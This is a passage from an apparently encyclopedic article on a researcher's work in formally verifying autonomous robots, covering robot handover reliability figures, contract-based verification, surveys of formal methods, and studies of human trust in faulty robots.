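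| Stage | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Formal model with guessed sensor errors | 100.0% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Real robot, ten people with ten handovers each | 88% |
| Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Formal model with measured sensor errors | 100.0% |
| The same, with one reading per sensor | 90.0% |
| The same, with grip failures | 88.2% |
| The same, with software failures | 88.0% |

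The first formal model assumed that the person was attentive and that each of the three sensors was right 95% of the time, a figure the team chose because it lacked data. All three sensors would then be right at once about 86% of the time. The robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so it almost never ran out of time, which was the only way it could fail in the model.

In simulation, the robot sometimes dropped the leg before the person could take it. Nobody had considered this possibility, so the formal model did not include it. The real robot dropped the leg far less often than the simulated one, only three times when the team had it pick up and carry the leg 100 times.

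Of the twelve failures in the trials with people, two were due to the robot's grip. In seven, the robot failed to detect that the person was pulling, and in three it misjudged where the person's hand was. The first simulation had not reproduced these sensor failures. The formal model included sensor errors, but as brief misreadings that the robot could correct by trying again. The real robot failed to detect pulling when people pulled more gently than usual, and someone who pulls too gently may well keep doing so. This explains why entering the measured error rates changed almost nothing until the team also limited each sensor to one reading per handover.

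The corrected simulation then exposed another fault. In one of 500 runs, the control program crashed because it could not connect to the robot's motion planner in time. This error had not occurred in a hundred trials with people and might never occur on the real robot, but the program had no way to handle it.

Webster and colleagues conclude that the robot meets the laboratory target but not the factory target, and that the agreement of three methods gives more confidence in this than any one alone. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The final formal result is the product of four success rates (92.9% for pressure, 96.9% for location, 98% for grip and 99.8% for software). The first three came from the trials with people, so the model was almost bound to reproduce the trials' overall result. The team had also tuned the simulation to match the same trials. For 88 successes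 in 100 independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, which already excludes the factory target. A stronger argument for combining methods is that their disagreements led the team to faults and mistaken assumptions that a single method had missed.

Eight of the ten volunteers had worked or studied in robotics, and all ten practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, so the 88% applies to trained and cooperative users. The task was also deliberately simple. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report to which Dixon contributed, lists as an open problem how to extend the approach beyond such narrowly defined tasks.

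For other requirements, one method could not always replace another. The team used the formal model to prove that the robot never hands over the leg to a person who is not ready. The trials could not test this, because every volunteer was ready every time. The formal model did not represent speed or distance, so the team checked those requirements by simulation and on the real robot. They found that BERT 2 sometimes moved too fast when returning to its starting position, in 20 of 98 recorded trials and 63 of 500 simulations. (The paper's text gives 78 violations in the trials, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 failures, which is closer to the failure rate in the simulations.) Webster and colleagues recommended a speed limit for this movement to avoid dangerous collisions.

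In September 2014 the project announced that *The fridge door is open*, a paper on the household robot, had won the Springer Award for Best Paper at that year's TAROS conference.

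## Her work at Manchester and her views on trustworthy robots

Dixon's closest colleagues at Manchester, Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, had also worked with her at Liverpool. According to the University of Manchester, the three worked together on a project from July 2020, just after her move, until March 2022. Fisher led the project, and Dennis and Dixon were co-investigators.

### The Autonomy and Verification group

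The University of Manchester's *Autonomy and verification* page lists six researchers in the group: Dennis, Dixon, Fisher, Emily Collins, Marie Farrell and Mehran Hosseini. They study how to program and verify systems that make their own decisions, and what standards and ethics should apply to them.

It is unclear who leads the group. Dixon writes on her page that she does, and her university profile also lists her as leader, but the group's page lists Dennis as "Area Lead". Dixon's page lists no activities after 2021, so Dennis may have taken over since then. Alternatively, "Area Lead" may be a separate departmental role.

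Dennis works on rational agents, programs that choose actions by reasoning about explicit beliefs and goals. In 2008 she, Fisher, Rafael Bordini and Berndt Farwer published a method for verifying groups of such programs. Her papers with Dixon deal mostly with robots in places that are dangerous or hard to reach. They include work on space robots (2019) and inspection robots (2021), each with several other authors, and the more general "Verifiable autonomy: From theory to applications" (2022).

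Since September 2023, Dixon has been one of 17 co-investigators on a five-year project that Fisher leads. The project is probably CRADLE, because the acknowledgements in *Safe-ROS* (2025), a paper on safety-critical robots, list CRADLE and the university among its funders.

### Verifying decisions separately from movement

In her 2020 talk, Dixon recommended building robots from separate modules whose internal workings engineers can inspect. In particular, she wants to separate an upper layer, which selects goals and plans, from a lower layer, which reads the sensors, drives the motors and avoids obstacles. Dixon formally verifies the upper layer, which may be a rational agent.

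This division suits her methods because a choice between plans is a discrete step that a temporal formula can describe, while the motion of an arm is continuous. The division may also help with certification. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), which Dixon, Dennis and Fisher co-wrote, argues that a rational agent can give reasons for its choices, which regulators and the public could use as evidence.

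Engineers can then verify each module by whatever method suits it and join the results by means of contracts. A contract states what a module assumes about its input, A, and what it guarantees about its output, G. Each module must satisfy

A(input) ⇒ ♦G(output),

which means that if the assumption holds, the guarantee eventually holds too. Dixon's example is a space robot in which one module proposes plans and an agent chooses between them. The agent assumes that every proposed plan contains the goal location, and guarantees that it will choose a shortest one:

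- assumption: for every p in PlanSet, goal ∈ p;
- guarantee: plan ∈ PlanSet, and length(plan) ≤ length(p) for every p in PlanSet.

The planner's guarantee must imply the agent's assumption, and so on along the chain. If the vision module is a black box, engineers can only test it, but they can still prove that the agent keeps its contract.

Such a proof does not show that the robot will reach the goal. If the vision module misses a rock, the agent may correctly choose the shortest plan and still send the robot into the rock. The contract also has a gap, because its assumption holds even when the planner produces no plans, leaving the agent nothing to choose from. A full specification would have to require at least one plan.

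### How other researchers verify robots

The summary is based on *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the 2018 survey that found testing and simulation insufficient. The survey covers formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying systems. The five authors searched for papers on robots from 2007 to 2018 and asked what makes robots hard to verify, which methods researchers use, and where those methods fall short.

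They divided the difficulties into two groups. Some come from outside the robot, such as modelling its surroundings and giving regulators and the public enough evidence. Others come from its design, for instance when it uses rational agents, works in a team or reconfigures itself.

Researchers most often described the robot as a set of states with transitions between them (33 cases, against 6 for logics, the next most common specific type). They usually wrote the requirements in a logic, often a temporal one. Model checkers were the most common tool, and theorem provers were much rarer. The authors believe this is because theorem provers require more expertise. Deductive verification still had few users in robotics thirteen years after Dixon, Fisher and Konev asked whether it had a future.

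The survey also identified practical obstacles. Many robot developers regarded formal methods as a complicated extra step that adds nothing to the product. Tools often could not read each other's models. Researchers also paid too little attention to the "last link", the step from a verified model to the program that runs on the robot. If a programmer makes a mistake in that step, the proof still holds for the model but no longer describes the robot.

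*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024. Its four authors included Farrell and Matt Luckcuck, who led the earlier survey, but not Dixon. They selected 181 papers from 20,764 search results. Model checking was still by far the most common method, with 130 papers. Runtime verification, which checks a system against its requirements while it runs, had increased substantially since 2013 and came second with 24. Theorem proving had 18, though it had grown in recent years.

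In the new survey, 17% of papers combined several formal methods, up from 13% in the earlier one. This is weak evidence of a trend. The difference is small, and Azaiez and colleagues warn that the surveys are hard to compare because they used different search terms and databases. The new search also explicitly named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have inflated the number of papers found on those methods relative to others.

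### Grasping space debris

Dixon worked on one such combination with Farrell, Nikos Mavrakis, Angelo Ferrando and Yang Gao. They studied a spacecraft that uses a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper to remove debris from orbit. The spacecraft must find a suitable place to grip the debris, grasp it and pull it closer without a collision.

According to the summary of the study in Farrell and colleagues' 2026 workshop report, the grasping system already existed when verification began. The researchers first modelled its hardware and software components in AADL, a language for describing system architectures. They then wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English and gives each sentence a precise meaning in time. The requirements covered the camera's three-dimensional image of the target, the choice of the best gripping point, collisions, where the gripper makes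 contact and how much force it applies.

Before the system ran, the team used the program verifier Dafny to prove properties of it for every permitted input. While it ran, they used monitors to compare its behaviour with the requirements. The proofs depend on the description of the system, so the "last link" matters especially when the software came first. A monitor checks the real system, but only during the current run, and may report a collision too late to prevent it.

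The researchers ran the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors could detect faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. Some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. These hardware problems are a stronger argument for monitors than the planted faults, which the researchers already knew about. Farrell and colleagues still list the transfer from simulation to hardware as an open problem for this system.

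### Trustworthiness beyond safety

In the 2020 talk, Dixon defined safety as showing that a robot does nothing that unnecessarily endangers a person. In her view, trustworthiness is broader, because it also depends on whether people perceive the robot as safe, useful and reliable, and it raises legal, ethical and privacy questions. One of her examples is a robot that fails to remind somebody to take their medicine, which could cause serious harm even if the robot passed every collision test.

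Dixon raised these questions but took no position on how a robot should resolve an ethical conflict. Her proposals in the talk concern engineering and regulation. Verification needs requirements, which she thinks should ideally come from specifications or standards. International safety standards inspired some of the requirements for BERT 2, the robot that hands over table legs.

She argued that researchers need to work with regulators on standards and routes to certification that suit autonomous systems better. Her page lists her as a member of AMT/010, the robotics committee of the British Standards Institution, though that entry may be out of date.

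Existing standards left out part of what she means by trustworthiness. ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, covers hazards such as a robot's shape, noise and movement. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that the standard did not consider the danger of people relying on a robot too much or too little. Dixon listed both excessive trust and lack of trust among the open challenges.

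### Obeying a faulty robot

Her evidence on trust came from the Hertfordshire experiment, in which 40 people took part. They rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy than a working one but obeyed it about as often. Each participant arrived at a friend's house for lunch, but the friend was out and the friend's robot was there instead. In the faulty version, the robot carried out the wrong selection and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

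The robot then made four odd requests. It asked participants to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, log in to the friend's laptop with a password it gave them, and look up a recipe there. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports that the type of request mattered more than the robot's faults, in particular whether the effects of the request could be undone.

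This supports Dixon's concern about excessive trust, but the participants' explanations suggest other reasons for their obedience. Twenty-six of the 40 said they were just following instructions, and six expressed regret. Eight mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally have acted this way. Salem and colleagues did not ask directly whether participants had complied because of the experiment, and they suspect that more than eight did. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have trusted the university rather than the machine.

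Researchers cannot easily remove this doubt. An ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment in which a faulty robot puts people at real risk, and participants who know a board has approved the study may feel safe whatever the robot does. The experiment also could not show that people trust robots too little. Salem and colleagues give only a hypothetical example of that, a patient who doubts the robot and ignores its reminder to take medicine.

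### Four ways for a robot to lose trust

In April 2019, Dixon attended a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Fisher, List and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics and Trust*, name her as a member of a working group on how people's trust in robots changes and how to repair it. The discussions led to a paper by Suzanne Tolmeijer, Astrid Weiss, Marc Hanheide, Felix Lindner, Thomas Powers, Dixon and Myrthe Tielman. The paper received an honorable mention at the 2020 conference on human-robot interaction, according to Tolmeijer (2020) in *Human Robot Interaction 2020*.

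Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, define trust as a person's willingness to rely on a robot to carry out its duties. They distinguish four kinds of failure that can damage it:

- In a design failure, the robot does what its designers intended, but they should have made it behave differently. For example, a command may be so unintuitive that people do not use it.
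- In a system failure, the robot does not do what its designers intended, such as when it stops in the middle of a room for no reason.
- In an expectation failure, the robot behaves as it should, but the user expected something else.
- In a user failure, a person does something they are not supposed to do, such as blocking the robot's path or tampering with it.

They applied this scheme to a robot that had spent just over a year in a care home across three deployments. They scored how often each failure occurred, from 1 (about once in 1,000 interactions) to 4 (likely in every interaction), and how badly it damaged trust, also from 1 to 4. They then multiplied the two scores to get a risk score.

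| Failure | Frequency | Damage to trust | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Robot does something unexpected | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Design | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Robot does not do something expected | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| User, unintentional | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Hardware | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| User, intentional | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The frequency of software failures came from the robot's logs. The robot had to ask for help with navigation 1,605 times, about once every two hours. People used it about 3.5 times an hour, so there was roughly one such failure for every seven interactions. Several other frequencies were informed guesses. The damage scores rest on qualitative judgement, including interviews; one participant called the robot "stupid" because it would start talking to a wall.

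The risk scores are a rough guide to priorities and do not measure expected harm. Each step from 1 to 3 on the frequency scale means about ten times as many failures, but multiplying the scores treats the steps as equal increments. Software failures therefore score only slightly higher than unexpected actions, although they are about ten times as frequent.

For each kind of failure, Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest remedies, such as an apology, a repair, an alternative way to do the task, or training for the user. They work out one remedy, explanation, in detail. Suppose a user sends the robot somewhere and it first turns on the spot to find out exactly where it is. A program can explain this by removing the effect "position known" from the turn and checking the plan again. Without that effect, the robot could not start driving, so the plan would fail. The robot can therefore tell the user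 that it turned to find its position, which it needed to reach the destination.

Formal verification can address only some of the failures in the taxonomy. Tolmeijer and colleagues expect it to help with system failures, while design and expectation failures call for experiments with users, because a robot can meet its specification and still have a poor design or surprise people. Software had the highest risk score in the care home, but navigation accounted for more than 99% of the software failures there, and Dixon's proofs about high-level decisions do not cover movement.

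In the Hertfordshire experiment, participants who saw the robot make mistakes reported trusting it much less in a questionnaire, but they were hardly less willing to rely on it. This makes it difficult to define trust. A designer who wants to repair trust needs to know whether to measure what people report or their willingness to rely on the robot, especially since restoring their confidence in a robot that is still faulty could put them in danger.

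### Uncertain surroundings and systems that learn

The other open challenges Dixon identified in 2020 included how to model uncertain, unstructured surroundings and how to verify and certify systems that learn. Learning is a particular problem for the architecture she favours. People can inspect a rule such as "if the tray is up and empty, lower it", but a neural network stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers, which do not readily translate into rules. If a network makes the high-level decisions, separating them from movement no longer makes them easy to inspect.

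Azaiez and colleagues found 31 papers that applied formal methods to robots with machine learning or similar components. The number published each year had risen since 2018 but was still no more than six in 2024.

In June 2024, Dixon took part in a five-day workshop on reliable autonomous systems at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands, where 11 case studies guided the discussions. Three were hers: the debris robot, the household robot and BERT 2. None of these depends centrally on machine learning. In the resulting report, Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off between explicit reasoning, which is often easier to understand and verify, and learned behaviour, which typically copes better with larger problems. They conclude that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved. For the household robot, they list the differing needs of the people involved and the way homes change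 as open problems.

Another of the workshop's case studies, a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, offers a partial solution. Its designers propose a physically separate safety system that runs alongside the main controller. In principle, such a system could stop a robot whose controller is too complex to verify. Engineers would still have to verify the safety system, and it could respond only to dangers its sensors can detect.
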